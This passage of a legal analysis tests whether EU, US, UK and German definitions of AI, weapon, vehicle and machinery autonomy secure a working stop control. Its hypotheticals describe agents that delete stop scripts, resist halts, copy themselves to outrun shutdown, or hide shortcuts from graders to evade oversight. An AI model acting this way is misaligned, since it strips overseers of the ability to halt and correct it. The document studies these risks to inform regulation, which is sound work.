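The "varying levels of autonomy" wording covers the agent in every version and tracks none of the five properties. The "human-defined objectives" wording tracks tool use at most, and only on a narrow reading. The European Commission has considered whether agents need their own definition. Its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently. It concludes that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient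 to cover AI agents", but calls the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The conclusion is correct about coverage, but a definition that covers all agents doesn't help anyone identify which ones they can switch off. The Act was never designed to answer that question at the definition stage.

A 2026 amendment to the Act uses the term "Agentic AI" without defining it. The term appears in a list of technology codes that the amendment added for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. The amendment did not change Article 3(1), as the comparison of old and new texts in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

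### When an agent sets its own intermediate aims

Mississippi's phrase "human-defined objectives" raises a problem that the EU wording avoids. The booking company told its agent to keep the service healthy. When the agent found a full disk, it decided to free some space and then to delete old files. Nobody at the company defined those aims, so a defendant might argue that the agent falls outside the definition.

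Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of autonomy in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Microsoft-funded study from Queen Mary University of London, and the distinction answers most of this argument. *Goal autonomy* is the freedom to set the goal, a freedom they say only the human user has. *Solution autonomy* is the freedom to choose the means. An AI agent has this second kind, and can plan its own steps, revise them as information comes in and recruit other AI systems to help. On this view, clearing the disk was a means to a goal that the company had defined, so the definition fits.

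The line is harder to draw when the goal is vague, because the agent has to fill in more of the goal itself. Suppose the agent, told to keep the service healthy, deletes five years of booking records because the site loads faster without them. A judge could say that it chose a poor means of keeping the service healthy, or that it decided for itself that "healthy" means fast.

The statute probably doesn't require the judge to choose, because Mississippi's definition covers a system that *can* make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. An agent that has drifted from its instructions tonight still qualifies, since it can still do the maintenance work it did yesterday. The same reading covers a sub-agent that got its task from the main agent and not from a person. If a drafter replaced "can" with "does", an operator could argue that its agent no longer met the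 definition once it stopped following instructions, which is when a regulator would most want the law to apply.

The EU definition needs no such help. It would still apply if training left the agent with an aim that nobody chose, such as staying switched on for its own sake, because that aim would be an implicit objective. Nannini and colleagues dismiss the idea of a system changing its own goals without external control as "the domain of science fiction". They may be too quick to do so, but the EU definition works whether or not they are right.

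A system with "human-defined" objectives may still escape human control, because an agent doesn't need goal autonomy to resist a stop. If it deletes the stop script because it can't keep the site running while switched off, it is using its solution autonomy to pursue the goal that the company gave it. Reed and colleagues list this among the risks of agentic AI, warning that a system may break free of constraints that hinder it from reaching its goal. Soares and colleagues' mathematical agent had the same incentive, even though its programmers had written its objective.

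### The duty to allow a stop

The EU AI Act requires human oversight in Article 14 rather than in its definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy, so Article 14 treats autonomy, which is also in the definition, as a matter of degree.

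The people the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, guard against over-relying on it, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

That last requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring interruptibility, but its wording weakens it in three ways. The list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The requirement joins intervening and interrupting with "or", so a provider could argue that a way to correct the system's decisions is enough, even without a way to halt it. It also sets no time limit for a halt, though a court would probably read some promptness into "effectively".

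If the maintenance agent were a high-risk system, Article 14 would distinguish between the two versions in the stop-control pair. The version with no stop command would break the law unless its provider could show that another way of intervening was enough or that a stop command would be disproportionate.

The reach pair is uncertain because it depends on what "the system" includes. Sub-agents running on the same model are presumably part of it. The job that the cloud provider has queued for 3 a.m. is harder to classify, since it is a fixed instruction in another company's scheduler, which on the Commission's reading isn't an AI system by itself. A provider could claim that the agent has halted even though the job is still waiting. The best reply is that a system isn't in a "safe state" if two servers will still be replaced at 3 a.m. with nobody in charge. That interpretation is reasonable,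 but a provider can't be sure of it until a court or an official standard confirms it.

Article 14 doesn't distinguish between the two versions in the compliance pair, because both halt on command and so satisfy the stop requirement. The resisting agent's failed attempt to delete the stop script would count as an anomaly that overseers must be able to detect, but the Act doesn't require the agent to accept the stop without resisting. In the task and tools pairs, an open-ended task or access to tools may raise the risk or the level of autonomy and so call for stronger oversight, but it doesn't change whether Article 14 applies.

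Deployers have a related duty to suspend a high-risk system once they have reason to think that it may present a risk. Reed and colleagues regard this duty as absolute, and point out that most of a deployer's other obligations under Article 26 require only care, such as training staff properly or keeping logs. The duty to suspend gives deployers their own reason to want a stop that works.

Authorities can also end a system's use by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that deployers already have. But the order goes to a company, and it succeeds only as far as the company can carry it out.

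### One agent that owes the duty and one that doesn't

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device. It can also be intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Even within those areas, the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, as long as the provider documents its assessment. According to the Commission's guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

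Suppose the booking company buys a second agent, this time from a recruitment software vendor. It reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and emails rejections. Nannini and colleagues place an agent of this kind in Annex III's employment category, whatever its provider calls the technology. The vendor is the provider and the booking company is the deployer. A recruiter who notices that the agent is rejecting everyone with a career gap must be able to override the ranking and, where appropriate and proportionate, halt the agent. Halting the agent won't recall the rejections it has already sent, but the power to reverse an output lets the recruiter put those applicants back on the list.

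The maintenance agent can delete every server the company rents, yet it isn't high-risk, because running a hotel booking site isn't one of the listed uses. It must still avoid practices the Act bans, and transparency rules apply if it deals with people directly or generates content. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to give it a stop control, so the company doesn't break the Act's oversight rules if it can't stop the agent, even though that may be a serious problem.

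This difference is sensible because Article 14 is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a wrongly rejected applicant suffers a kind of harm that a traveller facing a broken website does not. The booking company also has a strong commercial reason to want a stop control for its own servers. But an agent's effects don't necessarily stay with the company that runs it. Nannini and colleagues looked for another EU law that would fill the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, but its requirements only concern cybersecurity. General product safety law probably doesn't cover software that isn't part of a physical product. They conclude that no EU law requires an agent to be shown to do no harm in normal operation before it goes on sale.

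The same software can be classified differently depending on the use it is sold for. The maintenance agent would be high-risk if a vendor sold it for managing the safety systems of an electricity network, but probably not if the vendor sold it for speeding up the network's customer website. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, systems that serve only performance optimisation, automation or convenience don't perform a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

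Providers of general-purpose agents can't foresee every use. Nannini and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The provider can exclude high-risk uses by contract and by technical means, or design the agent to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. A customer who gives a general agent a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider. The booking company could therefore take on the provider's duties under Article 14 by asking its maintenance agent to sort job applications.

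Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026, two common ways of avoiding high-risk classification don't work. Putting a person in the loop doesn't remove high-risk status, Arthur Cox reports, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove it either, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That principle concerns classification, but it also supports the view that a stop should reach every agent in the group.

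The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions. If a developer finds in its own laboratory that a new agent deletes stop scripts, Article 14 doesn't yet apply, even if the product is a CV screener.

### When the duty begins

The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The stop requirement hasn't started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

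- **2 December 2027** for systems whose intended purpose is on the Annex III list, such as the CV-screening agent.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of the product law listed in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. It also obliges the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by the August 2028 date.

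The postponement also lets more products avoid the rules after they begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of that type and model is. A recruitment vendor that sells one copy of its agent in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same design in 2029 without adding a stop control. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

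For AI agents, much will depend on what counts as a change of design. Replacing the language model seems to be a significant change, although the Act doesn't settle the point. An agent that behaves differently because it has accumulated a year of notes in its memory is a harder case. Nannini and colleagues discuss a similar problem under the rules on "substantial modification", which determine when a system needs a new assessment. Those rules assume a distinct event, such as a software update, but an agent's behaviour may shift gradually without one. If courts took the same approach to existing products, an agent could become much harder to control without losing its exemption.

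### Overseeing an agent that may evade oversight

When Article 14 does apply, providers will have to decide what effective oversight of an agent involves. Nannini and colleagues identify two ways a language model might learn to evade oversight. It may imitate the many examples in its training text of people and organisations avoiding supervision. Further training by trial and error may also reward evasion, perhaps because a model that hides a shortcut from its grader gets a better score. In either case, the agent might evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid it.

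They therefore argue that providers should build oversight as an external constraint instead of relying on instructions to the model. An agent that summarises emails, for example, should have read-only access to the inbox, so that no model output could delete a message. In the compliance pair, this would make a resisting agent interruptible but not corrigible. Article 14 requires only interruptibility, which a provider can demonstrate more easily than a model's willingness to stop. But this doesn't remove Soares and colleagues' worry that such an agent may eventually find a way round the constraint.

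External controls also have to act in time. For irreversible actions, such as sending money or changing a live database, Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient if the remaining risk is unacceptable. In those cases they recommend confirmation before the action and automation limits that the deployer can adjust. They don't claim that Article 14 requires prior approval in every case. Because of the words "as appropriate and proportionate", the provider's risk assessment largely determines how much intervention is necessary. The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

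Nannini and colleagues recommend letting parallel branches continue during a pause if they don't depend on the held action, so that waiting for approval doesn't halt all work. This seems to favour what Khan treated as a defect in approval gates, that parallel branches keep running during a pause. The two positions are compatible if the deployer knows which kind of control it has. A recruiter who holds one rejection letter for review may be happy for interview bookings to continue. But if the recruiter presses "stop" because the whole ranking is wrong, the bookings need to stop too, and a control that worked like an approval gate wouldn't stop them.

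Fink, cited by Nannini and colleagues, warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. For example, a recruiter who supervises hundreds of automated decisions an hour may be able to stop the system but has little chance of knowing when to do so. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about regulation generally. They say supervisors need visibility, expertise and authority as well as the practical capacity to act, and that without these, oversight can become merely for show.

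The strongest conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law* is that providers can't lawfully market high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways they can't trace. Without a record of how an agent's tools, memory and permissions have changed, a provider can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed. Nannini and colleagues described this as the current legal position in April 2026, but the July amendment postponed the relevant requirements to December 2027 or later, so it is now a forecast of what the law will require. The technical standard on human oversight, which would give providers a recognised way to comply, was still a working draft in early 2026.

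### Rules for the model underneath

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the maintenance agent. Extra obligations apply to models that the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. A model enters this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the European Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", according to the Commission's *Recital 111* page. The Commission's FAQ on agents adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

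Annex XIII is therefore the one part of the Act that names tool access as a reason for treating AI differently. But it doesn't strictly track tool use, because the Commission weighs tools against other criteria, including the number of users and the size of the training data. A model without tools can be designated, and a model with tools can be left out. The designation also applies to a model, not to a particular agent. If both versions in the tools pair run on the same model, the designation covers both or neither, even though one can delete servers and the other can only write a report.

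The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, test it against attack, report serious incidents, keep it secure and manage systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice applies the duty to manage systemic risks to risks such as loss of control. None of these obligations gives the booking company a way to stop its own agent.

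## Testing definitions for weapons, vehicles and machines, which turn on the human's role

Rules for weapons, vehicles and factory machines define autonomy more concretely than general AI laws do. They describe what a person does, or no longer has to do, while the machine works, rather than placing the system on a scale of independence. "Autonomous" might mean that the machine doesn't need a person, that nobody is watching it, or that nobody can intervene. Only the last meaning makes a machine uninterruptible, and none of the texts below uses it. German law even includes the ability to switch off a car's driving system in its definition of "autonomous".

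### Weapons: who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a military directive better known as Directive 3000.09, uses three terms:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails.
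- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A weapon counts as autonomous here if it needs no human after activation. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself is autonomous even if a sailor is ready to abort. A "fire and forget" homing missile can be semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target before launch, although the pilot may be unable to call it back. So a semi-autonomous weapon can be harder to stop than an autonomous one, even though a person has more control over its choice of target.

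The Defense Department has good reason to define autonomous weapons by who selects the target rather than by whether someone can stop the weapon. The definition in its directive determines which weapons need either a senior review or an exemption. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. The law of war requires a decision about who is a combatant and whether an attack would harm civilians excessively, and an abort button doesn't make that decision. Many ordinary weapons, including bullets, also can't be recalled once fired. If the directive sorted weapons by whether someone could recall them, ordinary missiles would go to senior review, while a weapon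 that selected its own targets could avoid review by having an abort button.

That defence justifies the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons, but not copying it into a law on AI agents as a word for systems that people can stop.

### Where the line between the categories blurs

Under the two main definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if someone *intends* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so one weapon may meet both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator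 makes the final decision on each attack. On that account, the operating procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous, even if its software could select and engage targets alone.

The directive resolves the overlap according to what the department intends. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review if the department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify it outside that limit. This can work inside a chain of command, where a superior can discipline an officer who changes the mode. It would be a weaker safeguard in a law on commercial software, because the vendor may not know what its customers have switched on.

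The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example and excludes general classes, such as every tank of one model. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It's unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would count as the drones selecting targets themselves. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. The commander chose the target, but that choice now does little to determine what the drones will hit.

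Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator". This change matters less than it seems to, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which rules out a second computer program.

The 2023 wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Anyone relying on these definitions may need to check for a later version. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

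### The ship's gun in five pairs

Suppose two versions of the ship's gun are identical, except that one has an abort switch for the sailor and the other fires until its radar shows no more threats. Both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but only the one with the switch meets the definition of an operator-supervised weapon. So only the operator-supervised definition tracks whether the sailor can stop the gun.

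Operator-supervised weapons don't need senior review if they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. The version without the switch needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the navy receives it, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. The directive gives developers a reason to include a stop switch, which neither of the general AI definitions does.

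The definition also requires that operators be able to end an attack "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. If the sailor's abort command travels over a radio link that an enemy can jam, the gun arguably doesn't qualify unless it also ceases fire when the link drops. But the system only has to be "designed" to let operators stop it, so a gun with a well-designed switch that breaks in service still meets the definition.

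**Reach** is less certain. Suppose the gun passes its radar data to a launcher on another ship, and the abort switch stops only the gun. When the sailor uses the switch, the other ship keeps firing at the same target. Whether the gun still qualifies depends on whether the department treats the two as one weapon system. The reference to unacceptable damage favours treating them as one, since the damage is the same whichever ship's weapon causes it.

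In the **compliance** pair, one version of the gun accepts an abort, while the other tries to rearm itself and fails. Both definitions cover both versions. The directive's duties come somewhat closer to requiring corrigibility. Before the navy receives the gun, tests must show that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department's ethical principles for AI also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These duties give people the power to correct the weapon but don't require it to accept correction without resisting, although testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and might discover the attempt to rearm.

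The **task** pair is easy to get wrong because its two orders, "Shoot down the missile I have marked" and "protect the ship until Friday", differ in who picks the targets as well as in their end point. If the sailor marks every target in both versions, the gun is semi-autonomous whether it operates for a minute or a week. The definitions therefore don't track whether a task is open-ended, even though an open-ended task often leads people to let the machine choose the targets.

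In the "tools" pair, the version that fires is autonomous and the version that only shows the sailor likely targets is not, because the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among semi-autonomous functions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a program could choose most of a navy's targets without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a sailor pressed the button each time.

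None of these tests applies to an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons.

### The UN definition and the 2026 conference

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The chair's 2025 working text defined such a weapon, roughly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human user intervening in those tasks. Like the American definition, this describes a weapon that doesn't need a person, so a weapon with an abort button still qualifies if it can complete an attack when nobody presses the button. A supervisor who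 only watches doesn't intervene, so a state couldn't take its weapons outside the definition just by always having someone supervise them.

The working text has no legal force, and the convention's review conference in November 2026 didn't change that. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weaker agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start formal treaty negotiations to Russia, and reports that the convention's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028. They work by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report,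 seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico had wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

### Vehicles: why engineers avoid "autonomous"

Engineers usually describe self-driving cars with J3016, a voluntary standard from the engineering body SAE International, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. At level 3, the system does all the driving but may prompt a person to take over. A level 4 system handles its own failures within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a level 5 system has no such limits.

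The 2021 edition of J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" for several reasons. Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people later stretched it to mean any automated system. The word also hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from a remote centre. And in law, autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

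That last reason assumes what a test for corrigibility is supposed to check. The assumption is fair for a car's driving software, which has no evident reason to resist being switched off, but it would be a poor one for AI agents, since some have resisted shutdown in experiments.

The levels don't track interruptibility either. Under J3016, a level 3 system disengages as soon as the driver asks, but a level 4 or 5 system may delay. The delay can be justified, for example if a passenger who has just woken up grabs the wheel on a motorway. The manufacturer also assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so the level doesn't measure how the car responds when someone tries to stop it. A statute that applied to "level 4 vehicles and above" would cover both cars that hand over control at once and cars that delay.

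### The UK test: is anyone watching?

Section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines "autonomously", a word that SAE avoids. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

Under the UK Act, a car is travelling autonomously when nobody is driving it and nobody is watching in readiness to intervene. If a person in the driver's seat reads a newspaper while the car drives itself, the car is travelling autonomously, even though they could put the paper down and take the wheel. If they look up and keep their hands ready, the same car running the same software is no longer travelling autonomously, although the brake pedal works equally well in both cases.

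This fits the term's purpose in the Act, which sets out who is answerable for the driving and protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised self-driving feature drives. Whether that person was supposed to be watching is the right question for allocating blame, but the answer reveals little about the stop control.

The Act also distinguishes what a car is doing from what it can do. To pass the "self-driving test", a car must have a feature that its designer intends to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The car keeps its status even if its owner chooses to watch the road. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

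### The German definitions: a stop as a condition

By contrast, Germany's Road Traffic Act defines a vehicle with a "highly or fully automated driving function" by a list of equipment that includes a system the driver can manually override or deactivate at any time. The equipment must also recognise when the driver needs to take over and warn them early enough to do so. The definition is in section 1a, which dates from 2017 and concerns cars that drive themselves but still have a driver.

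The ability to stop the system is therefore part of the definition. The text joins "override" and "deactivate" with "or", so a car with no off switch still qualifies if the driver can overpower the steering. A car that allows neither falls outside section 1a.

Sections 1d to 1f, added in 2021, deal with vehicles that have no driver. Section 1d defines a vehicle with an autonomous driving function as one that both can drive itself within a fixed operating area and has the equipment listed in section 1e. That equipment must allow a "technical supervisor", a natural person who may be far away, to deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a safe standstill. It must also enable the vehicle to drive without the supervisor watching constantly. In this statute, "autonomous" therefore means that the vehicle needs neither a driver nor constant watching, but a person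 can always intervene. Section 1f requires the supervisor to deactivate the system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

The German definitions set the conditions for a permission, so a manufacturer gains nothing by leaving out a stop, as it could under the definition limited to software with a manual override. Section 1a allows people to use an automated driving function that meets the definition, and a driverless vehicle needs official approval for both the vehicle and its operating area. A manufacturer that leaves out the stop therefore loses access to the road. If the same wording appeared in a law that imposed a burden, such as a registration fee, the manufacturer could avoid the burden by leaving the stop out.

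### A driverless car with a remote supervisor

A driverless taxi illustrates the difference between the two countries. Suppose its supervisor in a control room is responsible for ten taxis and looks at one only when it sends an alert.

| Pair | UK, section 1 | Germany, section 1d |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control: the supervisor can halt the taxi, or can't | Covers both | Covers only the taxi that the supervisor can halt |
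| Reach: the command halts all ten taxis, or only the one that sent the alert | Covers both | Covers both if the supervisor can halt each taxi separately |
| Compliance: the taxi accepts the halt, or tries to block it and fails | Covers both | Covers both, as long as the halt always works |
| Task: one journey, or carrying passengers all day | Covers both | Covers both within the operating area |
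| Tools: the software drives, or only advises a human driver | Covers only the version that drives | Covers only the version that drives |

Under the UK definition, whether a taxi is travelling autonomously depends on what its supervisor is doing. If the company gave each taxi its own supervisor, who watched live video with a finger on the brake control, the taxi would no longer be travelling autonomously. If the company then replaced that supervisor with one who answers alerts, the taxi would become autonomous again without any change to its stop control. A duty to provide a working remote stop would have to come from elsewhere in the UK regime, such as the licensing rules for companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board.

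German law goes further in regulating what a supervisor may order. If the taxi is stuck behind a lorry, it can suggest a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line, for the supervisor to approve. It must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if the manoeuvre would endanger someone, it must refuse and stop safely. But it may never refuse deactivation. This division is sensible for a car, and it shows that a statute can require a machine to obey every order to stop without requiring it to obey all orders.

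If the radio link to the supervisor fails, or an intruder gains access to it, the taxi must stop itself. Without that rule, a taxi that lost its connection in a tunnel could keep driving, and the supervisor would be unable to deactivate it.

### Factory machines and the red button

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is enacted law, and under its adopted text, most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Its main stop requirement is that machinery generally needs at least one emergency stop device. This doesn't depend on autonomy, so it applies to a conveyor belt as well as a learning robot. The exceptions are hand-held machines and machines on which the device wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time.

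The regulation requires an emergency stop control to be visible and quick to reach, and to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The control must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. When several machines work together, the stop controls must also halt related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. A bottling line whose emergency stop halted the filler but left the capping machine running could break this rule. The regulation therefore distinguishes the two versions in the reach pair through a duty, whereas the stop requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act distinguishes them only on a favourable reading.

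For mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, the regulation does define autonomy. A machine is in autonomous mode when it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's *permanent* interaction, though it may still require a supervisor. If it has a supervisory function, that function must let the supervisor stop the machine remotely, and the machine must not operate while the function is inactive.

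The regulation also covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The correction rule is the closest provision here to a legal requirement for corrigibility, but it requires only that people be able to correct the machine, so a robot that tried to undo corrections but always failed could still comply.

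The trigger for these rules, "self-evolving" behaviour, is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to correct. A robot that learns a better grip every day may accept every change its engineers make, while a robot running a language model that finished learning before it left the factory may be harder to correct. On a narrow reading, the second robot's behaviour isn't "self-evolving", so the special duty to keep it correctable wouldn't apply. Both robots would still be legally required to have an emergency stop.

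### How far a machine travels before anyone reacts

A legal power to intervene "at any time" is useful only if the person acts soon enough. Before the person acts, the machine travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 13.9 metres every second. The delays below are assumptions for illustration, and the distances exclude braking.

| Machine and speed | 1.5 seconds: a person already watching | 5 seconds: a remote supervisor answering an alert | 10 seconds: a person returning from another task |
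|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless forklift, 7.2 km/h | 3 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| Car in town, 50 km/h | 21 m | 69 m | 139 m |
| Car on a motorway, 130 km/h | 54 m | 181 m | 361 m |

Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would add about 14 metres in town and 93 metres on the motorway. If a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the remote supervisor can't stop the taxi in time, because even someone already watching would need 35 metres. The stop button is still useful against a fault that lasts for minutes, such as a taxi repeatedly circling the same block.

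Vehicle rules allow for slow human reactions by requiring the car to keep driving until the driver takes over or it has to act on its own. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds after signalling the driver to take over before it begins its own emergency manoeuvre. At motorway speed, it can travel 361 metres in that time, steering itself while the driver puts down a phone and looks at the road. For sudden dangers, the car's ability to bring itself to a safe stop matters more than anyone's ability to interrupt it.

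The distance at which an attack begins can change a weapon's legal category. Imagine an attack drone that dives at 50 metres per second, with an operator who needs four seconds to see that the target is a bus and press abort. If the dive begins 500 metres away, the drone still has 300 metres in which to turn away when the operator presses the button. If it begins at 150 metres, the drone hits the bus after three seconds. The operator has an abort button in both cases, but only in the first is there a realistic chance to end the attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", as the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires. That definition implies a time limit but doesn't give a number, so it suits weapons of very different speeds but leaves reviewers to work out the limit for each one.

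### Why this works better for a machine in one place

These rules all rely on facts about physical machines that drafters rarely need to mention. A taxi is one object with a number plate, so "deactivate the vehicle" has a clear meaning. Most ground vehicles and factory machines are fairly safe when standing still. The damage a machine can do during a delay also has a physical limit. After ten seconds without a response, the taxi in town has travelled at most 139 metres, and it cannot have copied itself.

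Software that can copy itself has no such limit. Suppose an AI agent copies itself once a minute, and each copy does the same. After ten minutes, 1,024 copies are running. A person who then halts the original stops less than 0.1% of them. If they halt all but one, the remaining copy can restore the full number in another ten minutes. Real agents would reach the cloud account's limits on money and computing power well within an hour, but the agent's speed doesn't set those limits.

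Copying also undermines tests that tie a person to a particular machine. The German technical supervisor must be able to deactivate a particular vehicle, and an inspector can check this by pressing the button and seeing whether the vehicle stops. With a software agent, the inspector would first have to know which programs count as the system and where they are all running. If the UK wording were adapted to software, a person might satisfy it by watching one window "with a view to immediate intervention" while sub-agents worked unobserved on other servers.

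Weapons are beginning to pose the same difficulty. Anduril describes its Altius drones as working in teams under one operator, and Just Security suggests that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms instead of any single weapon. An abort button on each drone would then be less useful, because the operator might have to stop dozens of drones in the few seconds available to stop one.

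## Testing definitions written for software agents

A law has to identify a software agent by what it does for someone or what it can do. The oldest definitions come from contract law and were written when a typical software agent reordered warehouse stock. In 2026 American legislators tried to describe AI agents directly. Their drafts mention tools, delegation and multistep goals, and one refers to acting without the user's consent. None of these definitions depends on whether people can stop the program while it runs.

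### Programs that make contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has enacted, defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances", in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual. The definition helps settle whether a contract is valid if no person looked at it. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew of their actions or read the terms.

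AI agents easily fit this definition. Suppose the booking site's maintenance agent decides at 2 a.m. to subscribe to a $400-a-month monitoring service. The agent acted independently, so the company can't escape the contract merely because nobody was awake to review the purchase. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. It also discusses future programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

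The Act fits less well when the agent makes a mistake. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can often undo the transaction if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. But if the maintenance agent orders 100 licences instead of 10, the error is the agent's, not that of an individual dealing with the seller's program. On its wording, the rule doesn't help the company, which would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

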